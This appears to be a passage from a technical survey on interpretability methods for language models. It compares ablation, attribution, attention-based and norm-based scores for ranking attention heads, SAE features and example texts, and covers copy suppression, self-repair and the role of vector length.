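Rerunning the model with a component removed measures the component's total effect, which includes the responses of later components. Direct logit attribution measures its direct effect, which excludes those responses. In the earlier example, where a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, the direct effect is 5 and the total effect is 0.5.

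The direct effect measures what the component contributes to the prediction, and the total effect measures what the model loses when the component is removed. Measuring the direct effect takes less compute, because a researcher can swap the component's output in the final residual stream and recompute only the last step.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) chose texts by measured effect to study what attention head L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero). They replaced the head's effect on the output with an average and measured the increase in loss across OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They then sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect. These completions accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss.

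In 80% of the sampled completions, the head was lowering the probability of a word that the model was about to copy from earlier in the text. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. On "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To count as an example, a completion had to meet three conditions:

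- Before the head, a token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions, as read by the logit lens.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The finding connected two separately named behaviors. On sentences about Mary and John, earlier work had found "negative name movers", heads that lower the logit of the correct name. On repeated random tokens, Olsson and colleagues had found "anti-induction" heads, which attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and make it less likely. In both cases, earlier heads predict a token from the context and a later head suppresses it. Across several model families, the strengths of the two behaviors were strongly correlated among heads that showed both. A researcher who studied only the name task might have concluded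 that L10H7 makes the model's predictions worse, but it lowers the average loss on ordinary text.

The head lowered the loss on average, but it raised the loss on individual completions almost as often as it lowered it. Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Top examples ranked by how much removing a head increases the loss leave out all the completions where the head is harmful.

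The model's weights support the account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token is among the ten the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, when the residual stream contains the prediction of that token alone, the head attends to it most.

### What the 76.9% figure means

To measure how much of the head's behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else the head does. The special ablation changes the vectors that the attended tokens contribute to the head's output in two ways:

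1. It keeps the vectors only from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, and replaces the others with averages.
2. It projects each remaining vector onto its own token's direction in the matrix that produces the logits, and keeps the result only if it is negative, so the head can only suppress the token it attends to.

The researchers then compared the model's predictions with the original ones. If D₁ is the average KL divergence under the special ablation and D₂ the average when they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its mean, the share explained is

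1 − D₁/D₂ = 76.9%.

If removing the head's whole direct effect caused an average divergence of 0.1, removing everything except copy suppression would cause a divergence of 0.023. The 76.9% figure is a share of the head's average effect on predictions, not the share of texts on which it suppresses copying. It also leaves out indirect effects, but these were small. Ablating the indirect paths raised the loss by 0.0016, compared with 0.0102 for the direct path.

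The share was 82% for the net change in loss but only 45% for the absolute change, probably because the account fits less well on texts where the head isn't useful. L10H7 scored highest, but the procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so the 76.9% figure is less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored near zero. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or by how much.

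### Similar heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in models as large as Llama-2 13B, but with weaker effects. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a similar trend within the Pythia family. On the name task, the two strongest copy-suppressing heads lowered the correct name's advantage by 1.1 logits (about 25% of the final advantage) in the 410-million-parameter model and by 0.2 logits (about 5%) in the 12-billion-parameter model.

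It is less clear why such heads form. One theory is that they correct earlier heads that copy too readily. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) offers some support. Early in training, Pythia models prefer the wrong name on the name task. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 32% of the time. Replacing the outputs of 21 heads with averages raised the correct name's relative logit by 0.80, and further tests showed that these heads were copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses this name was still giving it less than 1% of its attention. In three sizes of Pythia, transplanting that head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought.

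*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy suppression in small models where the copying and suppressing heads work in parallel. The suppressing head in these models can't read the copying head's output, so it can't be reacting to that head's errors.

### Self-repair

The first main difficulty with ablation is self-repair, in which later components often compensate for the one removed. In GPT-2 Small, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the correct name's original 2.57-logit advantage by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

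Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text in models from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. One study measured this for each head by averaging over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, and the prediction improved. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship with the change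 measured after removal, so ranking examples by one or the other would give quite different top examples.

Some of this repair happens even when no later component changes its output. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the divisor in the final normalization falls from S to S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. If ℓ is the original logit and d the change in direct effect, the logit changes by

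(S/S′ − 1) ℓ + (S/S′) d.

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in length offsets more than half of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. Small numbers of MLP neurons also made up for part of the effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

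On the name task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to L10H7 and one similar head, which have less to suppress when the copying heads are removed. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the copying heads are no longer writing it.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components appear to compensate for an ablation because they were already opposing the removed component in the intact model, and removing it reduces that opposition. They gave four models true and false statements and gradually changed the neurons that carried most of the verdict. Of 81 later directions that could respond, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion, and 52 of these pushed against the verdict neurons' signal. If this account holds more generally, "repair" is a misleading name, because nothing in the model has to detect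 the damage. The ablation still understates what the removed component was contributing.

How much it understates this seems to depend on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues removed a similar amount of direct support for the correct name from six Pythia models. They then repeated the experiment while holding selected backup and copy-suppressing heads at their original outputs:

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Measured drop | Drop with responses blocked |
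|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing the heads slightly improved the answer, so a researcher who looked only at the measured effect would have judged the heads useless or harmful. In the three larger models, the output lost more than half of the support the heads had provided. The experiment covers one family of models and one type of sentence, so it doesn't show that self-repair is generally weaker in large models.

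### The choice of replacement

The second difficulty is that the measured damage depends on what replaces the component's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that if a head writes a constant vector plus a part that varies with the text, zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. Later layers may depend on the constant, so zero ablation can do more damage.

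Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these options with "peak ablation", which uses the most common value instead of the average. The two differ when values cluster around more than one point. They replaced individual entries of the heads' result vectors, chosen at random, and measured how often each model's top prediction was right:

| Replacement for half of the entries | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
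|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Values from random tokens | 27.5% | 26.1% | 24.8% |

The first three replacements gave similar results, while values from random tokens did much more damage. No method was consistently the least harmful. When 90% of entries in RoBERTa were replaced, accuracy was 11.2% with zero and 6.4% with the most common value. Random tokens are also an extreme choice for resampling, because many studies use values from a similar sentence.

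Part of the increase in loss after removing a component comes from the value inserted in its place, which can disrupt later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) therefore searches for the constant that gives the lowest loss. This constant carries no more information about the text than the values used in zero, mean or resample ablation, so any extra loss under those methods must come from the values they insert.

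The choice of replacement value matters less in some experiments. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B, and performance on grade-school math fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results from three replacements differed by no more than seven percentage points when researchers removed the components they had identified. When they kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions were preserved with zero ablation but only 3% with resampling. The choice seems to matter most when researchers replace much of the model.

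These studies compare average damage, and similar averages can hide large differences between texts. To see why using Ahmad and colleagues' method, suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. The midpoint, 2, doesn't indicate which statement is true. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement moves it past the value for "false". On the false statement, it moves the neuron further below the midpoint, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Zero ablation could therefore rank the two texts very differently from replacement with the midpoint.

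Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation because it changes the length of the residual stream most. It is sensible to repeat the ranking with a second replacement and check whether the top examples stay the same.

### The cost in model runs

Ranking texts for one component takes two runs per text, one with the component and one without. Scoring each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 10,000 texts takes 1.45 million runs, including one unmodified run per text, although researchers can process many texts at once. Huang's whole experiment used a few hundred short prompts and took 199 seconds on a laptop-class processor. Testing every neuron or SAE feature in a large model this way would take far more computation.

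Attribution would need only 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes in this example, so researchers can use it to rank components and texts, then ablate only the highest-ranking ones. Rushing and Nanda make a similar shortlist when they select the top 2% of tokens by direct effect. Selecting by direct effect suits a head like L10H7, whose effect is mostly direct, but it could miss the most important texts for an early head that affects the output through later layers.

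A shortlist can also miss components that matter only after others are removed. Gong and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well different scores separated GPT-2 Small's eight backup heads from the rest. The best attribution method on the intact model reached 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time reached only 0.603, so running the full set of ablations would not have helped. Their method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main copying heads, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This reached 0.941, and a gradient-based version reached 0.938, which suggests that attribution can find backup heads too if researchers recompute it after removing the main ones.

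## How far different scores pick out the same heads and examples

Ablation takes many model runs, so researchers often choose components first with a score that needs less compute. This is safe only if that score selects mostly the same components as ablation would. Several studies have compared the attention heads that different scores select, and most found little overlap.

### Twelve scores for inactive heads

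The broadest comparison is Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' study of inactive heads, which covers 12 scores and 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows six of the scores for a text of N tokens. As before, aᵢⱼ is an attention weight, vⱼ is a value vector, and rᵢ is the head's result vector before the output matrix is applied.

| Score | Formula | Head counts as inactive if the score is |
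|---|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ₁ | High |
| Average entropy of the weights | (1/N) Σᵢ (−Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ) | Low |
| First token's value norm | ‖v₁‖ | Low |
| Average value norm | (1/N) Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ | Low |
| Last token's output norm | ‖r_N‖ | Low |
| Average output norm | (1/N) Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖ | Low |

The other six divide each of these by its average over all heads in the layer.

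To compare the scores, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B on 100 passages from educational web pages and set each threshold so that about 10% of heads counted as inactive. They measured overlap as intersection over union, the number of heads both scores select divided by the number at least one selects. The highest overlap was 0.58, between the last token's output norm and the average output norm. If each score selected 100 heads, these two would share about 73. Two random lists of that size would share about 10, for an overlap of 0.05.

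First-token attention overlapped least with the other scores. It shared fewer than 19% of heads with each of them, except its layer-normalized version. A strong attention sink is therefore a poor predictor of which heads have the shortest output vectors.

### Which heads the models can do without

Two scores could pick out different heads and still be equally good at finding heads that a model doesn't need. To test this, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, with the heads chosen separately for each input, and looked for the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. They used MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, PIQA (physical common sense) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

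| Test | First-token attention | Best other score for each model | Models where first-token attention did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-14B |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B |

On MMLU, the average output norm divided by the layer average was the best score in eight of the 14 models. First-token attention was best in three others, by only 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points. It was not the best score on all three tests in any model, and some results varied a lot between tests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of heads that could be removed using first-token attention was 1% on MMLU and 31% on PIQA.

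The averages exaggerate the advantage of the other scores over first-token attention. For each model, the middle column shows the best of 11 scores, chosen using the same results, while first-token attention is a single score. The four OLMo-2 models also account for much of the gap on MMLU. Their averages are 1.4% for first-token attention and 16.9% for the best other score, compared with 5.9% and 10.3% in the remaining ten models.

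First-token attention may do badly in some models because their attention sink is elsewhere. OLMo-2 7B divides its attention between two sink tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. Other scores based on attention weights need not have this problem. The entropy score, for example, detects concentrated attention on any token, but it was not the best score for any model on any of the three tests.

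First-token attention also selected different heads on different tests. In the OLMo-2 model mentioned earlier, where each score selected 15% of heads, first-token attention selected more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 on MMLU. On PIQA it mainly selected heads in early layers, including more than half of those in layer 3. The relative output norm selected similar shares of each layer on all three tests. Text length may partly explain this, because attention weights tend to fall as a text gets longer. The MMLU prompts included five solved examples and were about 3,000 tokens long, while the PIQA prompts had no examples.

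The experiment is biased toward output norms because zeroing a head moves the residual stream by exactly the norm of the head's output. Ranking heads by output norm is therefore close to ranking them by the size of the intervention. Replacing outputs with their averages instead, which leaves any constant part in place, might have favored a different score. The result is good evidence about which heads one can zero, but weaker evidence about which score best describes what a head is doing. It also doesn't show which texts each score would rank highest for a given head.

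Other studies disagree about how well attention sinks predict the effect of removing a head. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing those with high first-token scores consistently had little effect on MMLU. This is compatible with the 12-score comparison if heads with strong sinks are usually dispensable but many other dispensable heads lack them. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that also process sound and video, and found that removing heads with similarly high sink scores could have opposite effects on performance. Removing one head with a score of 0.70 improved overall performance by 0.7%.

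### Attention patterns and causal effects

Scores meant to find important heads often disagree too. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the induction score with a function-vector score. The function-vector score is how much the probability of the right answer rises when researchers take a head's average output on prompts with correctly solved examples and insert it into prompts with scrambled examples. In seven of 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%.

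The two scores were still correlated, since the top heads on one had fairly high values on the other. Two scores can correlate across hundreds of heads even if their top heads are completely different, and researchers usually study only the top heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also found an apparently significant but noisy correlation between how much heads attend to the token to copy and how much they cause copying.

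*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the function-vector score with a measure of whether a head represents a concept similarly across languages and question formats. The top 20 heads on each measure had almost no overlap, although both kinds of head were in similar layers.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences matter in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers ranked the heads by several scores, zeroed them in that order, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from zeroing the same number of random heads.

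| Heads ranked by | Largest extra loss compared with random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated causal effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Consistent representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Attention to the symbol that occurs once | At most 0.3 points | – |

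The most surprising result is in the last row, where scoring heads by their attention pattern would select heads that matter less than average. These heads attend to the single B in AAABAAA, which seems useful, and people completing the patterns also looked at that symbol. Removing 800 of these heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. The heads selected by attention pattern also seemed unimportant on eight other tasks, including retrieval and few-shot learning.

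Scores that estimate the same quantity agree much better. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues compared measured causal effects with gradient estimates from attribution patching. The two had a correlation of 0.983 and shared 19 of their top 20 heads. Most heads have an effect close to zero, so the high correlation partly reflects agreement on the strongest heads. Gradient estimates can be much less accurate on other tasks, as Zhang and Wang's results showed.

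### Where a head attends and what it writes

The studies above mostly change several things at once when they switch scores. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* includes a more controlled comparison of attention weights with projections. The paper looks for heads that retrieve a fact from a long text when the question and answer share no wording with the relevant passage.

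Let φⱼ be token j's contribution, through one head, to the logit of the correct answer. If the relevant passage has m of the text's N tokens, the head's score is

Σ φⱼ over the passage − [m/(N − m)] Σ φⱼ over all other tokens.

The second term is the total contribution of the rest of the text, scaled down to the length of the passage. If a 10-token passage contributes 1.5 and the other 990 tokens contribute 9.9 in total, the second term is 9.9 × 10/990 = 0.1, and the score is 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4. A control version is the same except that it uses the attention weight in place of φⱼ.

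The researchers then replaced the query vectors of each method's top heads with averages and used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, to compare the model's answers with the correct ones. In Qwen3-8B, doing this to 50 heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000 for heads chosen by projection and to 0.148 for heads chosen by the attention-only control. An older method looks for heads that attend to the token the model produces. When it was applied to the same kind of prompt, replacing the query vectors of the heads it chose lowered the score only to 0.337. The attention-only control, which does not use the head's output, therefore achieved more than half of projection's improvement over the older method.

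Changing the heads chosen by the projection score did more damage than the control in three of six models, about as much in two, and less in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, with 20 heads changed, ROUGE-L was 0.118 for the control and 0.369 for the projection score. Adding information about what a head writes made the method more reliable, but it didn't help in every model.

The researchers checked whether the test was circular, that is, whether removing any heads that push directly toward the answer would necessarily lower the answer's logit. They changed heads whose contributions to the answer came mainly from outside the relevant passage, and this had about as little effect as changing random heads.

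Only two of the top ten heads by projection were also in the top ten by activation patching in Qwen3-8B, and only three were in Gemma-3-12B. The paper suggests treating its top heads as important collectively rather than individually.

### Combining tokens and normalizing by layer

Small changes to a score can also change which heads it selects. The last-token and average output norms use the same vectors, but about a quarter of the heads they selected in Llama-3.1-8B were different. On MMLU, a version of the average norm was the best score in nine models and a last-token norm was best only in Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though the model's answer to a multiple-choice question comes from the last token's position.

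Dividing each head's score by its layer's average preserves the ranking of heads within a layer on a given text, but changes how they compare with heads in other layers. Suppose the heads in one layer have norms of 1, 2 and 3, and those in another have norms of 10, 20 and 60. The two smallest norms are both in the first layer. After dividing by the layer averages, 2 and 30, the two smallest values are 0.5 in the first layer and 0.33 in the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, only about 61 of every 100 heads selected by first-token attention were also selected when that score was divided by the layer average.

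### How text length affects a maximum norm

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, used norms to rank texts instead of heads. They wanted to choose math problems for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first removed each of the model's 784 heads in turn and scored it by

increase in loss on olympiad-style problems − 0.5 × increase in loss on simple arithmetic.

This gave 46 heads that seemed especially important for reasoning. Each of 17,186 problems then received the score

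(1/46) Σₕ maxₜ ‖aₕ,ₜ‖,

where aₕ,ₜ is the output of head h at token t. In words, they took each head's largest output norm on the problem and averaged over the heads.

These scores had a correlation of 0.568 with problem length. We would expect some of this from taking a maximum, because a head has more chances to produce a large value in a longer text. If each token independently had a 1% chance of exceeding a given norm, a 50-token problem would contain at least one such token 39% of the time, and a 300-token problem 95% of the time.

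Chen and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the length, then ranking problems by how far they were above or below it. The correlation with length fell to 0.013. The share of the top tenth of problems that were also among the longest tenth fell from about 44% to about 11% (an overlap of 0.286 before and 0.057 after), which is about what chance would give.

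Using the length itself or its square root gave similar results, and the lowest tenths under the three corrections overlapped by 0.74 to 0.89. Correcting for length at all therefore mattered more than the form of the correction. But if longer problems really do require more activity from these heads, the correction removes that effect too.

The choice of heads also affected the ranking of problems. When Chen and colleagues left out the arithmetic term, the new set of heads had an overlap of 0.48 with the original set, and the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.605. With any weight from 0.25 to 1 on the arithmetic term, the correlation with the original ranking was about 0.94 or higher.

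Training on the lowest-scoring tenth of problems improved results on three math tests by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points compared with training on random problems, while the highest-scoring tenth helped less. Problems ranked highest by 46 randomly chosen heads gave similar average results to those ranked highest by the reasoning heads, though the results varied more between training runs.

### Ranking features in Claude 3 Sonnet

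Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, made an early comparison of activation, attribution and ablation in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of the model and looked at which features were involved in completing "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". For the output, they used the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Albany".

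The five features with the largest ablation effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps toward the answer. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the top ten by ablation, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution.

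In a second prompt, John wants to be alone, and the model has to predict how he feels. Excluding features that respond to the start of the text, the top feature by both activation and attribution was one for wanting to be alone. The next two features by activation just responded to the words "be" and "alone". Across both prompts, the correlation with ablation effects was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

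These results come from two prompts, and Templeton and colleagues describe the basketball prompt as "somewhat cherry-picked". They also found that a different comparison word could bring up less relevant features. Shu and colleagues later found the same pattern in Gemma 2 on a larger set of questions.

These comparisons rank features on a given text. They don't show whether activation and attribution would choose different texts for a given feature. Suppose feature 1 raises the target logit by 0.01 per unit of activation and feature 2 by 1 per unit:

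| | Activation on text A | Activation on text B | Attribution on text A | Attribution on text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

On both texts, feature 1 ranks first by activation and feature 2 ranks first by attribution. Yet each feature has the same top example under both scores, text A for feature 1 and text B for feature 2. A feature's top examples can differ between the two scores only if its effect per unit of activation varies between texts.

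### Top examples for the same head

Two scores may select different attention heads but give the same top examples for each head, or select the same heads but give different examples. No published study seems to have compared the top examples of the same language-model heads across several of these scores.

The nearest evidence concerns individual tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used a head's weights to calculate how strongly attending to one token promotes another. One can simply list the token pairs with the highest values, but this favors tokens with long embedding vectors (the vectors the model starts from), and a few tokens may fill the list. The alternative is to look first for tokens that the head amplifies most, using the ratio

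‖M e‖ / ‖e‖,

where e is the token's embedding and M combines the head's value and output matrices. For the same heads, the two methods gave substantially different lists.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* traces which training texts helped to form an induction head, and compares two scores by the texts they pick out. Using only the prefix-matching score worked worse than using the whole head, including its output. However, the texts that helped to form a head may not be those on which it is most active now.

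Researchers have directly compared top examples for image classifiers. In the comparison by Achtibat and colleagues, activation and relevance mostly selected different images.

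## Whether the length of a vector carries information the model uses

Projection and cosine similarity can rank texts differently because only projection depends on the vector's length. A residual stream vector of length 100 with a cosine of 0.1 has a projection of 10, while one of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 has a projection of 9. Which is the better example depends on whether the rest of the model uses the extra length.

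### What each block reads

Most current models normalize the residual stream on its way into every attention layer and MLP block, usually with RMSNorm (root mean square normalization). For a vector x with d entries,

RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g,

where g holds a learned scale for each coordinate. Doubling x also doubles ‖x‖, so the result stays the same. If every entry of g is 1, both (3, 4) and (30, 40) become (0.85, 1.13). LayerNorm, the older method that BERT uses, also subtracts the mean of the entries, but it too gives the same result for x and 2x.

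For directions that come from the model's weights, this settles which score matches the computation. A neuron with input weights e receives, before any bias,

e · RMSNorm(x) = √d ‖g ⊙ e‖ cos(x, g ⊙ e).

The factors before the cosine are constant, so ranking tokens by their cosine with g ⊙ e gives the same order as ranking them by the neuron's input. Ranking them by e·x can give a different order.

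### Why the length of a component's output still matters

A block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original vector. The length of that output affects the direction of the sum:

- (10, 0) + (0, 1) = (10, 1), which turns the residual stream by 6 degrees.
- (10, 0) + (0, 10) = (10, 10), which turns it by 45 degrees.

Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0). Adding an output of (0, 1) turns it by about 6 degrees, while adding (0, 10) turns it by 45 degrees. Both outputs point the same way, but the second changes the input to later blocks far more. The effect depends on the output's length relative to the residual stream, since adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) would also turn it by 45 degrees. The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, so an output of a given length usually has less influence in a late layer.

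The norms of head outputs are therefore meaningful even though normalization discards the length of the whole vector. *From Concepts to Components* scores heads by cosine, which ignores these norms, so a head whose output points exactly along the concept vector scores 1 even if the output is too short to make a difference. But cosine also prevents heads with long outputs in unrelated directions from ranking highly. Dividing a head's projection by the length of the residual stream, (u·h)/‖x‖, would account for both direction and relative length.

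### Changing direction and length separately

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested how much length matters in Qwen3-8B. They took 500 random pairs of tokens and gave one token either the direction or the length of the other. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL divergence. Across the three layers they tested, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 and grew with depth. This fits the explanation above, because a change in length matters only through what later layers add, and fewer layers remain after a deeper one.

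The ratio of 219 probably exaggerates the difference, because two random tokens can have similar lengths but very different directions. When Naihin and Stambler instead multiplied lengths by factors from 0.5 to 5 and replaced directions with random ones, the ratio at layer 18 was 3.5.

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) made the comparison fairer by moving each vector the same distance whether they changed only its length or rotated it at constant length. They did this to every token's vector in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where vectors typically have lengths of 15 to 25.

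| Distance moved | Increase in loss from changing length | Increase in loss from changing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 |

Direction mattered more than length at every distance, but the ratio of their effects fell from about 43 to 2.2. On subject–verb agreement, length mattered more. At a distance of 5, changing lengths lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing directions lowered it only to 87.9%. Vardhan and Teja suggest that length encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation between length and depth was weak (0.14). Length added little information about parts of speech. A simple classifier identified them with 82.3% accuracy from the full vector, 81.6% from direction alone and 29.7% from length alone.

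These results are compatible with the normalization formula. Shrinking a vector increases the relative weight of everything later blocks add to it, which can do damage even if no block uses the length itself.

The findings also varied between models. In TinyLlama, a small model that uses RMSNorm, changing vectors' lengths by small distances did about five times as much damage as changing their directions. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is the cause, but both types discard length. The cause may also be that TinyLlama's vectors are shorter, so moving them the same distance rescales them by a larger factor.

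### Sparse autoencoders that score by cosine

The activation of a standard SAE feature depends on a dot product, so it grows with the length of the input. Naihin and Stambler replaced this score with

sᵢ(x) = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + cᵢ,

where x is the activation after subtracting a learned center, wᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, and a, b and cᵢ are learned numbers. Setting a = 1 gives the dot product, apart from a constant factor, and a = 0 gives the cosine.

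In SAEs with 65,536 features trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the exponent a settled at about 0.26 when all features shared it. With this exponent, if one token's vector is eight times as long as another's and has the same direction, its score is 1.7 times as high (ignoring cᵢ), instead of eight times. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

The low exponents are weaker evidence than they seem, because training started from a = 0. At layer 27, the average per-feature exponent was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens of training and 0.36 after 500 million, so it might have kept rising with more training. SAEs also need some information about length to reconstruct their input. In an early test with pure cosine and no learned scale, 97% of features stopped activating.

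The table compares the SAEs. To measure single-feature accuracy, Naihin and Stambler picked the feature that best separated the classes in each of eight text classification datasets. To rate interpretability, they had a language model describe 1,000 features of each SAE and predict where each feature would activate.

| | Standard score | Shared exponent | One exponent per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
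| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Single-feature accuracy, all datasets | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Single-feature accuracy, sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 |
| Features rated interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

The cosine-based scores clearly improved single-feature accuracy without worsening reconstruction, but they did not make features more interpretable. The gains varied by dataset. With one exponent per feature, accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 at recognizing languages, but only from 0.712 to 0.715 at recognizing product categories. This version did worse than the standard SAE only on sentiment. Naihin and Stambler take this as a sign that length carries information about sentiment, but the version with a shared exponent did slightly better than the standard SAE there.

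The experiment most relevant to ranking texts kept a trained SAE's weights and changed only the score. Switching a standard SAE to the cosine-based score raised single-feature accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, and switching a cosine-trained SAE to the dot product lowered it from 0.766 to 0.698. The same directions therefore identified labeled concepts better when length counted less. Reconstruction got worse in both cases, which matters for an SAE but not for ranking texts.

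Naihin and Stambler removed feature directions from the residual stream and checked whether cosine or the dot product better predicted the effect on each token. The result varied by layer. Cosine did better for about 44% of features at layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. In Pythia-2.8B, which uses LayerNorm, that share fell from 100% at layer 8 to 40% at layer 24. They suggest that LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean preserves some information about length. This can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling a vector does not change LayerNorm's output.

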